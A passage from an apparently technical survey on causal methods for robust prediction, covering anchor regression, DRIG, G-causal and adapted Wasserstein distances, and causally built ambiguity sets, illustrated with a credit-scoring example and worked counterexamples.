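The first term measures variation within groups and the second measures differences between them. For a numerical anchor, ē is the part of the error that a linear regression on the anchor can predict.

Suppose half the lender's records come from a bureau whose timing makes balances read 0.5 too high, and half from one where they read 0.5 too low. The average errors in the two groups are −0.5·b2 and +0.5·b2, so the second term in anchor regression is 0.25γ·b2². Shifting X2 by a adds b2²a² to the mean squared error, which equals the second term when a² = 0.25γ. Anchor regression therefore minimises the worst error over all shifts of X2 up to 0.5√γ. To guard against shifts up to 2, the lender sets γ = 16 and obtains the weights (5/6, 1/6).

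Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove the same equality for every linear structural causal model of this kind. For any weights b, the objective equals the worst mean squared error over shifts in the directions in which the anchor moves the variables, with a squared size up to γ times that seen in training. The equality holds because the prediction error is linear in the noise and the shifts, so a shift adds the square of its effect on the prediction error to the mean squared error. The groups show how large this added term is for shifts of the size seen in training, and γ multiplies it.

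At γ = 1, the two terms add up to the ordinary mean squared error, so the method is least squares. As γ grows without limit, the method makes the average error zero in every group if it can. This is the instrumental variables method, which economists use to estimate causal effects when a feature and the target share a hidden cause. It recovers the causal coefficients if the anchor affects Y only through the features, is unrelated to the hidden causes, and moves the features in enough independent directions.

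In an example from Rothenhäusler and colleagues, anchor regression with an intermediate value of γ predicts better under a shift in a feature X than either least squares or the causal coefficient. An anchor of −1 or +1 and a hidden variable H both affect X, and Y := X + 2H + noise. H and the noise terms each have variance 1. The causal coefficient of X is 1, but least squares gives about 1.67 because X also carries information about H. Anchor regression with γ = 5 gives about 1.29. If X shifts by 1.8, the mean squared errors are about 4.7 for least squares, 5 for the causal coefficient and 4.3 for anchor regression.

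### Shifts in variance and nonlinear models

Anchor regression learns only from differences in averages. Suppose the second bureau measures balances less precisely instead of shifting them, so that X2 := Y + 3V in its half of the records. The average error is then zero in both groups, so the second term of the objective vanishes and anchor regression gives the same answer for every γ.

Shen and colleagues designed a method, Distributional Robustness via Invariant Gradients (DRIG), to use such differences. It requires a reference environment whose noise is no larger than that of the others in any direction. Writing L₀ for the mean squared error there, L_e for the error in environment e and w_e for weights that add up to 1, DRIG minimises

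L₀ + γ·Σ w_e·(L_e − L₀).

At γ = 0 this is least squares on the reference environment, and at γ = 1 on the pooled data. With the two bureaus weighted equally, the extra term is γ·½·(9 − 1)·b2² = 4γ·b2². DRIG therefore protects against shifts of X2 up to 2√γ, although X2 never shifted in training. The weights are (5/6, 1/6) at γ = 1 and (17/18, 1/18) at γ = 4.

Let S₀ and S_e be the matrices of second moments (average squares and products) of the noise terms in the reference environment and in environment e. Shen and colleagues prove that, in general, DRIG minimises the worst error over all noise distributions whose second moments do not exceed S₀ + γ·Σ w_e·(S_e − S₀) in any direction. When the environments differ only by shifts in the mean of the noise and the reference has no shift, DRIG and anchor regression coincide. With two environments, anchor regression can protect against disturbances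 in at most two dimensions, but DRIG can protect against disturbances in every direction if the second environment disturbs every variable.

The data determine the directions of the ambiguity set but not its size. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that without data from the test distribution, the user has to choose γ using domain knowledge, much as DRO users choose a radius.

These guarantees assume linear relations. *Causality-Inspired Robustness for Nonlinear Models via Representation Learning* (Sola, Bühlmann and Shen, 2025) extends them to nonlinear models. A neural network first compresses the features into a few latent variables, in which the causal model is assumed to be linear, and DRIG then predicts Y from those variables. The network only has to recover the latent variables up to an invertible linear transformation plus a constant, because the regression can undo both. Under this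 condition, the method provably has the lowest worst-case error among all square-integrable predictors, linear or not. The proof also assumes that noise and interventions follow elliptical distributions, a family that includes the Gaussian, and that the average effect of an intervention on Y passes through the latent variables.

In simulations by Sola and colleagues, the method had lower errors than ordinary neural network training, which in turn did better than invariant risk minimisation, the method of Arjovsky and colleagues. Sola and colleagues suggest that invariant risk minimisation did worse than ordinary training because it aims at arbitrarily strong interventions, while the simulated ones were of finite size. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) instead makes nonlinear predictions by combining the anchor penalty with boosted decision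 trees.

### Changes to the target and to hidden causes

The minimax theorem excludes interventions on Y, under which the causal predictor can do far worse than least squares. If interest rates rise, for example, borrowers with the same income may all get into deeper trouble, shifting Y. The best weights against shifts of Y up to S are 1/(2 + S²) on X1 and (1 + S²)/(2 + S²) on X2, the reverse of those for shifts of X2. As S grows, the best predictor relies on the card balance alone, because the balance reflects the new trouble and the income loss does not. Anchor regression can learn this if the anchor shifts Y in the training data, so it sometimes protects against changes under which the causal predictor does badly.

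Hidden causes create a similar difficulty. If poor health both lowers an applicant's income and raises their expenses, regressing financial trouble on income loss mixes the two effects, so the coefficient is not the causal one. Even a lender that knows the causal coefficient may predict badly. In an example from Rothenhäusler and colleagues, the shift affects the hidden cause itself, and least squares and anchor regression with γ = 5 both predict better than the causal coefficient, whatever the size of the shift.

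Christiansen and colleagues prove a stronger negative result for interventions that make a feature depend on a hidden cause in a new way. They construct linear models that produce exactly the same training data but differ under such interventions, so no method can identify the best worst-case predictor from that data. For any coefficient other than the causal one, some model consistent with the data makes the worst-case error exceed the best achievable by an arbitrarily large amount.

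### Missing values and missing environments

Christiansen and colleagues show that knowing the causes of Y is not enough to guarantee good predictions outside the range of the training data. If the relation between Y and its causes may be any continuous function, then for every predictor there is a model that fits the training data perfectly and on which the predictor does arbitrarily badly. A guarantee is possible if neither the true function nor the predictor has a slope above K, the two agree on the training range, and interventions take the features at most δ beyond it. If the interventions also remove any dependence on hidden causes, the worst error is at most 4δ²K² above the best possible. This bound grows with distance from the training data, which the causal approach was meant to make irrelevant. With K = 1 and δ = ½, the bound is 1, as large as the causal predictor's whole error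 in the worked model.

The environments may also differ too little. In one simulation from *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (2026), an anchor with values −1, 0 and 1 shifted an effect of Y by only 0.3 times the anchor's value. Anchor regression and DRIG stayed much further from the causal coefficients than the paper's own estimators, even when γ was chosen for the best worst-case performance on the test data. In the worked model, guarding against a shift of 2 with an anchor this weak would require a γ of about 67, and a γ that large would also magnify any sampling error in the group averages.

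Increasing γ does not help if the environments never move the relevant variable. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026) gives an example in which anchor regression with the environment as its anchor does not approach the causal coefficients even as γ tends to infinity. In the worked model, if regions differ only in X1, the average error in each region is proportional to 1 − b1 − b2, which least squares already sets to zero. The weights therefore stay at (½, ½) for every γ, and the score remains as exposed to gaming through X2 as it was under least squares.

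## Why a small Wasserstein distance can hide a large causal effect

A lender estimating whether a lower interest rate would prevent defaults can get the wrong answer from an estimated distribution, even one very close to the true distribution in Wasserstein distance. Cheridito and Eckstein show with a small example that causal effects can be discontinuous in this distance, and Visentin and Cheridito show the same for the error of a causal predictor. Both papers remove the discontinuity by restricting the transport plans.

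### Wine, wealth and health

Cheridito and Eckstein's example concerns whether drinking wine improves health. A person's wealth is ε or 0, each with probability ½. Among people with wealth ε, 90% drink wine and 90% are healthy, and the two are independent. Among people with wealth 0, both figures are 10%, and the two are again independent. At either level of wealth, drinkers and non-drinkers are equally likely to be healthy, so the average treatment effect of wine is 0 for every positive ε.

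Now let ε reach 0. Wealth is the same for everybody, and the two groups merge into one:

- 41% drink and are healthy, since ½ × 0.81 + ½ × 0.01 = 0.41.
- 41% do neither.
- 9% only drink, and 9% are only healthy.

Among drinkers, 0.41/0.5 = 82% are healthy, compared with 18% of non-drinkers. Wealth does not vary in this distribution, so adjusting for it makes no difference, and the computed effect is 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64. But the W1 distance from the earlier distributions is only ε/2, because moving only the wealthy half of the population by ε turns one into the other.

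The jump occurs because a treatment effect depends on conditional distributions. To calculate it, an analyst compares drinkers with non-drinkers at each level of wealth, then averages over wealth. The transport cost depends only on how far points move. When the two levels of wealth are nearly equal, a transport plan can merge two groups with very different habits and health by moving points only a short distance.

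The size of ε depends on the units of the ground cost, so giving more weight to differences in wealth would keep the distributions apart if wealth has two fixed levels. If wealth is continuous, some people's wealth differs by arbitrarily little, and no finite weight per unit guarantees a minimum distance between them.

### Predicting a sign

Visentin and Cheridito's example has two variables. X is ε or −ε with equal probability, and its effect Y is the sign of X, so Y is 1 or −1. For every positive ε, X determines Y and the best predictor has a squared error of 0. In the limit as ε goes to 0, X is always 0 and Y is 1 or −1 with equal probability, so the best prediction is 0, with a squared error of 1. The W1 distance between the joint distribution for a given ε and the limit distribution is ε.

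The certificates of Wasserstein DRO still hold in this example because each concerns a fixed predictor. The linear predictor b·X has a squared error of (1 − bε)², which changes smoothly with ε. The lowest error over all predictors jumps because the best predictor also changes with ε, and its weight, 1/ε, grows without limit as ε approaches 0. If the lender caps the weight at K, the lowest error for small ε is (1 − Kε)², which approaches 1 without a jump.

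Both examples depend on conditional distributions that change more steeply as ε shrinks. The probability of drinking wine rises from 0.1 to 0.9 over a distance of ε, and Y goes from −1 to 1 over a distance of 2ε. *Causal Partial Identification via Conditional Optimal Transport* (2025) cites a result that rules out such behaviour when the rate of change has a fixed limit. An analyst who can justify that limit has less reason to worry about using the ordinary distance, but a Wasserstein ball does not impose it.

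Finite samples have the same defect. Suppose X is uniform between 0 and 1 and Y is an independent coin toss. No two people in a sample share a value of X, so X determines Y exactly within the sample. More data bring the sample closer to the true distribution in Wasserstein distance, but the lowest error any predictor can achieve on the sample stays at 0, when it is 1 on the true distribution.

### Transport plans that respect a causal graph

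The remedy is to forbid some transport plans. Let G be a causal graph without cycles, with variables numbered so that causes come before their effects, and let pa(i) be the direct causes of variable i. Cheridito and Eckstein's definitions have three parts.

- **G-compatible distribution.** A distribution of Z is G-compatible if some structural causal model with graph G can produce it. Equivalently, it is the product of the conditional distributions of each variable given its direct causes.
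- **G-bicausal coupling.** This is a transport plan that builds each new value from the old value, the direct causes in both versions, and fresh independent noise: Z′_i = g_i(Z_i, Z_pa(i), Z′_pa(i), U_i). The same must hold in the other direction, from Z′ to Z.
- **G-causal Wasserstein distance.** W_G(P, Q) is the smallest average cost E[d(Z, Z′)] over all G-bicausal couplings of two G-compatible distributions P and Q, where d is the ground cost.

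A G-bicausal coupling therefore follows the graph and matches each variable's conditional distribution in P with its counterpart in Q, one mechanism at a time. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) notes that these couplings can also be read counterfactually, with Z′ as what would have happened to the same individual under the other model.

The transport plan that gives the small distance in the wine example breaks the rule because it assigns wealth based on wine and health, which are effects of wealth. When the plan is run backwards, from the limit to a positive ε, everybody starts with zero wealth. The plan then makes 98.8% of healthy drinkers wealthy (0.405 out of 0.41), but only 1.2% of unhealthy non-drinkers.

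Without this information, the plan has to move probability mass to account for the change in mechanisms. In the limit, half of all people drink, whatever their former wealth. Matching the wealthy group's 90% with this 50% means changing the habits of at least 40% of them, and the same holds for the other group. Matching health adds another 0.4 on average. For the wealthy, a 90% chance of being healthy has to be matched with 82% for the half who end up as drinkers and 18% for the rest, which leaves gaps of 0.08 and 0.72. With the sum of the moves in each variable as the ground cost, the G-causal distance is 0.8 + ε/2, which does not shrink to zero as ε does.

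The same ground cost gives these distances between each example and its limit:

| Example and graph | W1 distance | G-causal distance | Causal quantity, before and in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth → wine, wealth → health, wine → health | ε/2 | 0.8 + ε/2 | Treatment effect: 0, then 0.64 |
| Sign example, X → Y | ε | 1 + ε | Lowest causal error: 0, then 1 |
| Sign example, Y → X | ε | ε | Lowest causal error: 1, then 1 |

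The last two rows contain the same distributions and differ only in the direction of the arrow. If Y causes X, the causal predictor of Y cannot use X, so its error is 1 throughout, with no jump.

### Treatment effects and overlap

Cheridito and Eckstein prove that treatment effects are continuous in the G-causal distance under a condition called overlap. Suppose the treatment is either given or not, the outcome is bounded, and the ground cost is the sum of the moves. Overlap requires that, whatever the values of the treatment's direct causes, the probability of treatment lies between δ and 1 − δ for some positive δ. Then there is a constant C such that, for any two G-compatible distributions that satisfy the condition,

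|effect under P − effect under Q| ≤ C · W_G(P, Q).

In the proof, the mean outcome if everybody received the treatment is written as E[T·O/e(T)], where T is 1 for treated people and 0 for others, O is the outcome, and e(T) is the probability of treatment given its direct causes. Moving from P to Q changes all three factors. The transport cost includes the changes in T and O. The change in 1/e(T) is at most 1/δ² times the change in e(T), and under a G-bicausal coupling the average change in e(T) is no larger than the average change in T. Under an ordinary transport plan, it can be larger. In the wine example, the plan with low transport cost leaves everybody's drinking as it was, while the probability of drinking given wealth changes by 0.4.

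The constant from the proof is C = 2K(1 + 1/δ²), where K also grows as δ shrinks. For outcomes between 0 and 1, K is 1/δ. With the wine example's overlap of δ = 0.1, C is 2,020. Two effects on such an outcome cannot differ by more than 2, so this bound is informative only at distances below about 0.001. Bounding the three factors separately reduces the constant to 2(1/δ + 1/δ²), or 220, which is still large.

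In general C must be at least 1/δ, so it has to grow as δ shrinks. Suppose a lender gives a random 1% of borrowers a payment holiday, and compare a world in which all the recipients default with one in which none do. If the other borrowers behave identically in both worlds, the G-causal distance is 0.01, but the effect of the holiday differs by 1. A treatment that almost nobody receives adds little to any average transport cost, even if it has a large effect on those who receive it.

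### Prediction from causes

Visentin and Cheridito prove a similar result for the causal predictor and for other decisions that may use only the target's direct causes. Let V(P) be the lowest expected loss of such a decision under P. If the loss is convex in the decision and has Lipschitz constant L in the target, then

|V(P) − V(Q)| ≤ L · W_G(P, Q).

The reason is that a good predictor under Q can be converted into one for P. For each person in P, the transport plan gives a distribution of matching people in Q, and the new predictor averages the old predictions over that distribution. Because the loss is convex, averaging does not raise the expected loss, and replacing Q's targets with P's adds at most L times the transport distance. The G-bicausal restriction means the averaged prediction uses only variables upstream of the target. Given the direct causes, variables further upstream add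 no information about the target, so a predictor based on the direct causes does at least as well.

In the sign example, the ordinary plan fails this test. Starting from the limit, it moves a person with X = 0 to ε if Y is 1 and to −ε if Y is −1, so the converted predictor would need Y as an input to predict Y. For absolute error, which has L = 1, the best loss also jumps from 0 to 1, so the theorem's bound of 1 + ε is almost exact. Squared error has a finite L only if targets and predictions are bounded.

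The theorem also applies to the finite sample in which X determines Y. The sample's G-causal distance from the true distribution is at least 1, however many people it contains, because the lowest absolute errors under the two distributions differ by 1. The usual finite-sample guarantee for Wasserstein balls therefore has no direct counterpart for raw samples under the G-causal distance.

### Small changes to the equations

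A distance can also be too strict. If it put every pair of slightly different models far apart, continuity would be easy to prove and useless. Cheridito and Eckstein rule this out for models whose equations are Lipschitz. Let P come from equations f_i with noise U_i, and Q from equations g_i with noise V_i. Then

W_G(P, Q) ≤ C · Σ_i [largest difference between f_i and g_i + W1(U_i, V_i)],

where this C depends on the graph and on the Lipschitz constants of the f_i.

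The proof runs both sets of equations on noise terms matched as closely as possible. This produces a G-bicausal coupling, because each pair of values depends only on its direct causes and its own noise. In the chain X1 → Y → X2 from the worked model, where every coefficient is 1, the formula gives C = 3. Shifting X1 by 0.1 moves all three variables by 0.1, for a total of 0.3, which equals the bound.

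For shift interventions in a linear model, this coupling moves every point by the same vector, as the best ordinary plan does, so the G-causal distance of a shift equals its ordinary distance. The G-causal distance is stricter for changes like those in the two counterexamples, where several mechanisms change at once. Setting everybody's wealth to 0 and leaving the other equations alone would leave 10% of people drinking and 10% healthy, which is not the limit of the wine example.

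These properties make such couplings useful for building ambiguity sets, as in *Designing Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization Using Structural Causal Optimal Transport* (2025), and for training generative models. *Extended Wasserstein-GAN Approach to Causal Distribution Learning* (Tamano and Imaizumi, 2026) uses a related distance for such training, which compares outcomes only between people with the same treatment and covariates.

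### The older problem of decisions over time

Researchers in operations research and finance encountered this discontinuity earlier, in problems with decisions made in stages. *Adapted Wasserstein Distances and Stability in Mathematical Finance* (Backhoff-Veraguas, Bartl and colleagues, 2019) illustrates it with two models of an asset price over two periods. Suppose that in the first model the price is 100 tomorrow, and 110 or 90 the day after with equal probability. In the second, tomorrow's price is 100.01 on the paths that end at 110 and 99.99 on those that end at 90. The W1 distance between the models is 0.01. An investor who can buy or sell one share tomorrow makes nothing on average in the first model, but a certain 9.99 in the second, because tomorrow's price shows whether the price will rise or fall the day after.

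Pflug and Pichler (2026), in *Approximation of Multistage Stochastic Processes*, explain why simpler problems avoid this failure. If the decision-maker chooses once, before seeing anything, Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality limits the error in the optimal cost. In a multistage problem, each decision may depend only on what has been observed so far. Its value therefore depends on the conditional distribution of the future given the past, which the ordinary Wasserstein distance does not control.

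The adapted Wasserstein distance, or nested distance, which Pflug introduced in 2009, allows only transport plans that respect this order. At each date, a plan may use a path's past, but not its future, to choose the new price, and this must hold in both directions. The adapted distance is the G-causal distance for a graph with an arrow from each variable to every later one. Backhoff-Veraguas and colleagues prove that an investor's maximum expected utility, when position sizes are limited, is Lipschitz in this distance. Bartl and Wiesel (2022) study how such values respond to small changes in the model in *Sensitivity of multiperiod optimization problems with respect to the adapted Wasserstein distance*. The restriction matters equally for AI agents that act in sequence.

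Errors at early stages can grow. Pflug and Pichler bound the total distance by multiplying each stage's error by the expansion factors of all later stages and adding the results. An expansion factor measures how much a difference in history can affect the next stage. With three stages and an error of 0.1 at each, the bound is 0.3 if every factor is 1, and 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.7 if every factor is 2. To approximate a process, they draw several possible continuations from each history. Observational data seldom contain more than one continuation per history, which is why a raw sample does so badly.

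*All Adapted Topologies are Equal* (Backhoff-Veraguas, Bartl and colleagues, 2019) shows that the adapted distance is, in a precise sense, no stricter than necessary. Any notion of convergence that makes the values of all optimal stopping problems continuous, such as choosing when to sell an asset given its price so far, must be at least as strict as the adapted one. The paper also shows that definitions proposed independently by the probabilist David Aldous, the economist Martin Hellwig and others agree with the adapted distance on which sequences of processes converge. Cheridito and Eckstein's theorems show that the G-causal distance is strict enough for treatment effects, but not that every weaker distance would fail.

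### The triangle inequality, the graph and hidden causes

The G-causal distance can violate the triangle inequality, so it is not a true metric. Cheridito and Eckstein found three distributions on a chain of three variables with distances of 0.585 from the first to the second, 2.24 from the second to the third, and 2.925 from the first to the third. The last distance exceeds the sum of the other two by 0.1. In the first and third distributions, the middle variable is constant, so it can't carry information from the first variable to the last. In the second distribution, the middle variable encodes the first, so transport plans to and from that distribution are less constrained.

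The failure of the triangle inequality breaks the argument that extends a Wasserstein guarantee from sampling error to shifts, because the distance from the estimate to the deployment distribution can exceed the sum of the distances due to sampling error and the shift. Bounds on effects and losses are safer. An analyst can apply the continuity theorem to each step and add the two bounds, because differences between numbers obey the triangle inequality.

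The analyst also has to know something about the graph. Visentin and Cheridito stress that their method takes the graph as an input, which the modeller must obtain by other means. For the two continuity theorems, the analyst needs the correct causal order but doesn't need to know every missing arrow. If the order is right, adding the absent arrows changes neither the treatment effect nor the lowest causal error, since variables further upstream add no information once the direct causes are known. Adding them also cannot increase the distance, because more arrows allow more transport plans. The adapted distance therefore suffices for both theorems. But the order is still causal knowledge, and in the sign example reversing a single arrow changes the distance from 1 + ε to ε.

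Hidden common causes are a more serious limit, because G-compatibility requires independent noise terms. Suppose researchers in the wine example never recorded wealth. The joint distribution of wine and health is the same for every ε, including 0, so every transport distance between the recorded distributions is zero. The effect computed from the graph wine → health is always 0.64, although the true effect is 0 whenever ε is positive.

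## Ambiguity sets built from a causal graph

The plain Wasserstein ball led to a prediction of zero for every applicant because its ground cost let the opponent falsify records of lost income as easily as card balances. A compromise is to keep the ball and its duality theorems but use causal knowledge to decide which changes have a low ground cost, which have a high one, and which are impossible.

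### A ball in which only X2 moves

Suppose the ground cost of moving X1 or Y is infinite, so a transport plan can change only X2. The duality argument for the features-only ball then gives

worst root-mean-square error = training root-mean-square error + r|b2|.

As before, setting b1 = 1 − b2 removes X1 from the prediction error and leaves (1 − b2)U − b2·V. The lender therefore minimises

√((1 − b2)² + b2²) + r|b2|.

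At b2 = 0, increasing b2 lowers the square root at a rate of 1 and raises the penalty at a rate of r. Both terms are convex, so if r ≥ 1, no positive b2 lowers their sum. A negative b2 makes both terms larger. For r ≥ 1, the minimum is therefore at b2 = 0 and b1 = 1, which is the causal predictor. For r < 1, the solution is b2 = ½(1 − r/√(2 − r²)).

| Radius | Best weights on (X1, X2) | Training error | Certificate |
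|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | (0.69, 0.31) | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| 0.75 | (0.81, 0.19) | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| 1 or more | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |

The threshold is 1 because at that radius the opponent can subtract U from X2, which turns X2 := Y + V into X2 := X1 + V. The card balance then reflects the recorded loss of income but none of the applicant's other trouble, so it provides no information about Y beyond what X1 provides, and no predictor can have an error below 1.

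Every change in the ball, including this one, is a soft intervention on X2. Since X1 and Y keep their joint distribution, any new distribution corresponds to some equation X2 := f(X1, Y, noise). The plain ball therefore failed because of its ground cost, and a Wasserstein ball with a better ground cost can represent interventions well.

At radii of 1 or more, though, optimising over the ball just removes X2, which the lender could do without optimisation. The ball is more useful at smaller radii, where the resulting predictor uses some of the information in X2 and still has a lower worst-case error than the causal predictor.

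### Pricing a change at its source

With many features, the modeller needs a systematic way to set the ground cost. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Through the Lens of Structural Causal Models*, Ahmad-Reza Ehyaei, Golnoosh Farnadi and Samira Samadi derive it from the structural equations of the features. They assume each feature is a function of its direct causes plus independent noise. Subtracting the part that the causes predict leaves the noise, and the ground cost between two people is the distance between their noise terms.

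In one of their examples, income depends on gender plus twice the level of education. Raising education by 0.05 also raises income by 0.1, so the ordinary distance, which adds up the differences, is 0.15. The causal cost is 0.05, the size of the original change. Their main concern is fairness, so changing a sensitive attribute such as gender has a causal cost of zero, even when the change also affects education and income. Changing the target has an infinite causal cost.

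They prove that strong duality still holds when different people can be at distance zero. For linear equations and squared error, the worst-case root-mean-square error is the training error plus r‖w‖. Each entry of w is how much the prediction changes in total when one unit is added to one non-sensitive feature's equation. If there are sensitive attributes with a limited range, the training error is computed with those attributes set to their worst values for each person. For nonlinear equations, they prove a similar formula that is accurate for small radii.

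This cost does not recover the causal predictor. In the worked model, adding one unit to X1 also raises X2 by one, so w = (b1 + b2, b2). At radius 2, the certificate is 9 for the causal predictor, 8.7 for least squares and 2 for predicting zero, which is almost the same bad ranking as before. The ball holds Y fixed while X1 moves, although a real loss of income would change both. The lender therefore has to know which features cause the target, as well as how the features affect each other, and assign a high cost to changing those causes. As the cost of changing X1 grows, the penalty approaches r|b2|.

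Ehyaei and colleagues tested their method on the Adult census data, the COMPAS data on reoffending and a synthetic dataset, with 100 random seeds. They fitted linear equations to the two real datasets and trained logistic regressions. They measured unfairness as the share of people who would get a different decision if they moved by at most 0.05 or 0.01 in the causal distance. The method had the lowest share in every setting but was slightly less accurate than ordinary training. This is evidence that the penalty makes decisions less sensitive to small causal changes, but they did not intervene on the test data.

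### A ball around the noise

Another construction puts the ball around the distribution of the noise and leaves interventions out of it. Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, use it to link a detailed causal model to a simpler one, such as a model of individual cells to a model of an organ. A good link gives the same answer whether an analyst intervenes in the detailed model and then simplifies, or simplifies first and then makes the corresponding intervention. Their method has four steps:

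1. Recover the noise terms in each model by inverting its equations.
2. Place a Wasserstein-2 ball around each noise distribution.
3. For every hard intervention on a known list, replace the relevant equations and run the altered noise through the rest.
4. Choose the linear map between the models that has the smallest average mismatch over the interventions, under the worst noise in the balls.

The radius no longer depends on the size of the intervention, because the analyst changes the equation directly and leaves the noise unchanged. A plain ball needs a radius of at least 1.73 to contain any hard intervention on X2. This approach requires a list of the interventions and either the equations or good estimates of them. One theorem gives a radius that covers the true noise distribution with high probability. Another shows that, under each intervention, the worst mismatch exceeds the training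 mismatch by at most the budget of the simple model's ball plus the budget of the detailed model's ball multiplied by the largest factor by which the map can stretch any vector.

A noise ball does not by itself favour causes over effects. Suppose the lender puts such a ball around all three noise terms in the worked model, with equal transport costs. Adding a vector d to the noise changes the prediction error by c·d, where c = (1 − b1 − b2, 1 − b2, −b2). The worst root-mean-square error at radius r is therefore the training error plus r‖c‖. Because the noise terms have variance 1, the training error is ‖c‖ and the total is (1 + r)‖c‖. Least squares minimises this at every radius. Changes to the noise in X2 favour relying less on X2, changes to the noise in Y favour relying on it more, and here the two cancel exactly.

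Whether the noise terms must stay independent also matters. *Designing Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization Using Structural Causal Optimal Transport* requires independence. It fixes the structural equations and lets only the separate noise distributions vary, so the opponent cannot use U to hide the applicant's trouble. If only V can change, the opponent's best move is to multiply it by 1 + r, and the best weight on X2 is 1/(1 + (1 + r)²), which never reaches zero.

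| What may change | Best weights at radius 1 | Best weights at radius 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both features, in any way | (0.21, 0.35) | (0, 0) |
| All noise terms, in any way | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.50) |
| The noise in X2, independently | (0.80, 0.20) | (0.90, 0.10) |
| X2, in any way | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

A lender who expects noisier balance readings would choose the third row, and one who expects applicants to hide their trouble would choose the last.

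Fixing the equations makes the ambiguity set smaller than a ball in the G-causal distance, which respects the graph but ignores how strong each effect is. In a simulation where age affects education, *Designing Ambiguity Sets* compared the worst expected values of several functions over the two sets. For the squared difference between age and education, the value over the G-causal ball was 5.5% higher at radius 0.1 and 29.6% higher at radius 0.4. For their sum, it was higher by about 1% or less.

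The independence condition also reduces the data needed. With three independent noise terms, 1,000 borrowers provide a billion combinations of noise values, which the equations turn into synthetic borrowers. In a Wasserstein-1 problem with known equations and one-dimensional noise terms, halving the radius takes four times as much data, compared with 1,024 times as much for a plain ball in ten variables.

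Felekis and colleagues tested noise balls by adding random noise to held-out data from synthetic models, battery manufacturing and coloured images of digits. On the linear synthetic data, a non-robust version was slightly better when there was little contamination and much worse when there was a lot. With fully contaminated data, the average errors were:

| Method | Battery manufacturing | Coloured digits |
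|---|---|---|
| Non-robust version | 320 | 22,201 |
| Robust, radius from the theorem | 297 | 215 |
| Robust, best radius tested | 268 | 48 |

The battery results are weak evidence because the standard deviations were between 142 and 168. The digit results are much clearer, and there the robust method also beat the best competing method, which had an error of 471. But the theorem's radius was about three times the best radius for the digits and about half the best radius for the batteries. Like the theoretical radius of a plain ball, it accounts only for sampling error.

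### Decisions over time

In sequential problems, the order of events provides some causal knowledge. DRO under adapted transport uses this order to stop the opponent from changing today's price according to what will happen tomorrow. Researchers call transport plans that obey this restriction "causal", but the word refers only to time, and the modeller needs no causal graph.

Jiang and Obłój (2024), in *Sensitivity of causal distributionally robust optimization*, calculate how fast the worst case grows with the radius of such a ball. With squared costs on the change at each date, the worst expected value of an outcome f is

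E[f] + δ·√(Σ_t E[g_t²]) + terms that vanish faster than δ,

where δ is the radius. To find g_t, take the derivative of f with respect to the price change at date t, then average it over the possible futures, given the path up to t.

For example, suppose a price rises or falls by 1 on each of two days, independently and with equal probability. A trader buys one share after a rise and sells one short after a fall, so the profit is the product of the two changes, D1·D2. The derivative of the profit is D2 with respect to the first day's change and D1 with respect to the second day's. An opponent who can see the future can use both, and the expected loss grows at a rate of √2. Under adapted transport, the first day's derivative averages to zero because D2 is still unknown on day one, so the rate is only 1. If the price must also remain a fair game, with no expected gain or loss on any day, the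 second theorem in the paper gives a rate of 0, which is correct because no trading strategy makes or loses money on average in a fair game.

The theorems cover small changes in how each day's outcome depends on earlier ones. They give a rate of growth, so the certificate is only approximate at any positive radius. *Higher-Order Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein and Adapted Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems* (2026) gives conditions for a more accurate second-order approximation in fair games.

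For larger radii, *Data-driven Multistage Distributionally Robust Linear Optimization with Nested Distance* (Gao, Arora and Huang, 2024) proves that, in linear problems with a fixed policy, the worst case over an adapted ball around the whole process breaks down exactly into a series of one-stage problems, each with an ordinary Wasserstein ball. If the stages are independent in the reference model, solving these problems backwards also gives the best robust policy, including what to do on paths that never occurred in the data. But when the uncertainty affects only the right-hand sides of the constraints, such as the demand a supplier must meet, the optimal policy under Wasserstein-1 costs is the same as without robustness.

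### Generating data that respect the graph

Causal structure can also improve training data. When recent data are scarce, modellers often add synthetic examples from a generative model. Visentin and Cheridito argue that such a model should be close to the true distribution in the G-causal distance, because the lowest error a causal predictor can achieve may differ sharply between distributions that are close in the ordinary Wasserstein distance.

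They use a normalizing flow, a neural network that turns simple noise into realistic data through an invertible function. Their version has one layer per variable, and each layer changes only its own variable, based on that variable's direct causes. They prove that such flows can approximate any sufficiently smooth causal model on a bounded range. They also prove that ordinary maximum-likelihood training controls the G-causal distance, which is at most a constant times the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

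Their first experiment used random linear models with Gaussian noise and ten variables, two of which were targets. Each possible arrow was present with probability 0.5. After training, they repeatedly picked a non-target variable and replaced its equation with another linear one. They measured an intervention's strength as the average change in the equation's output.

- Under weak interventions, a regression on all the variables did better than one on the targets' direct causes, because it had more information.
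- As the interventions grew stronger, the worst-case error of the full regression rose rapidly, while that of the causal regression stayed stable. But the full regression's median error hardly changed.
- Causal regressions trained on 10,000 synthetic examples from standard generative models were also stable, but had much larger worst-case errors than those trained on examples from the new flow, which had learned from 10,000 real samples.

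The second experiment tested portfolios of 100 stocks chosen using 20 market factors. The performance measure was the Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by the standard deviation of returns. This ratio stayed stable for causal portfolios under a wide range of interventions but fell quickly for non-causal ones, beginning with the worst cases.

Both experiments support the theory, including its prediction that causal methods do worse than non-causal ones when interventions are weak. But the simulations gave the flow the correct graph and never changed the targets' own equations, so they do not show how the method performs when the graph is wrong or those equations change.

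### Wrong arrows and estimated equations

Unlike the plain ball, the compromise can fail if the causal graph is wrong. Suppose the lender has the worked model backwards, believing that X2 causes Y and Y causes X1, and so lets only X1 move. At any radius above about 0.41, the best predictor in this ball ignores X1 and puts a weight of ⅔ on X2, with a certificate of 0.67. If applicants shift X2 by 2, the actual error is 2.44. Least squares, with an error of 1.5, and predicting zero, with an error of 2, would both do better.

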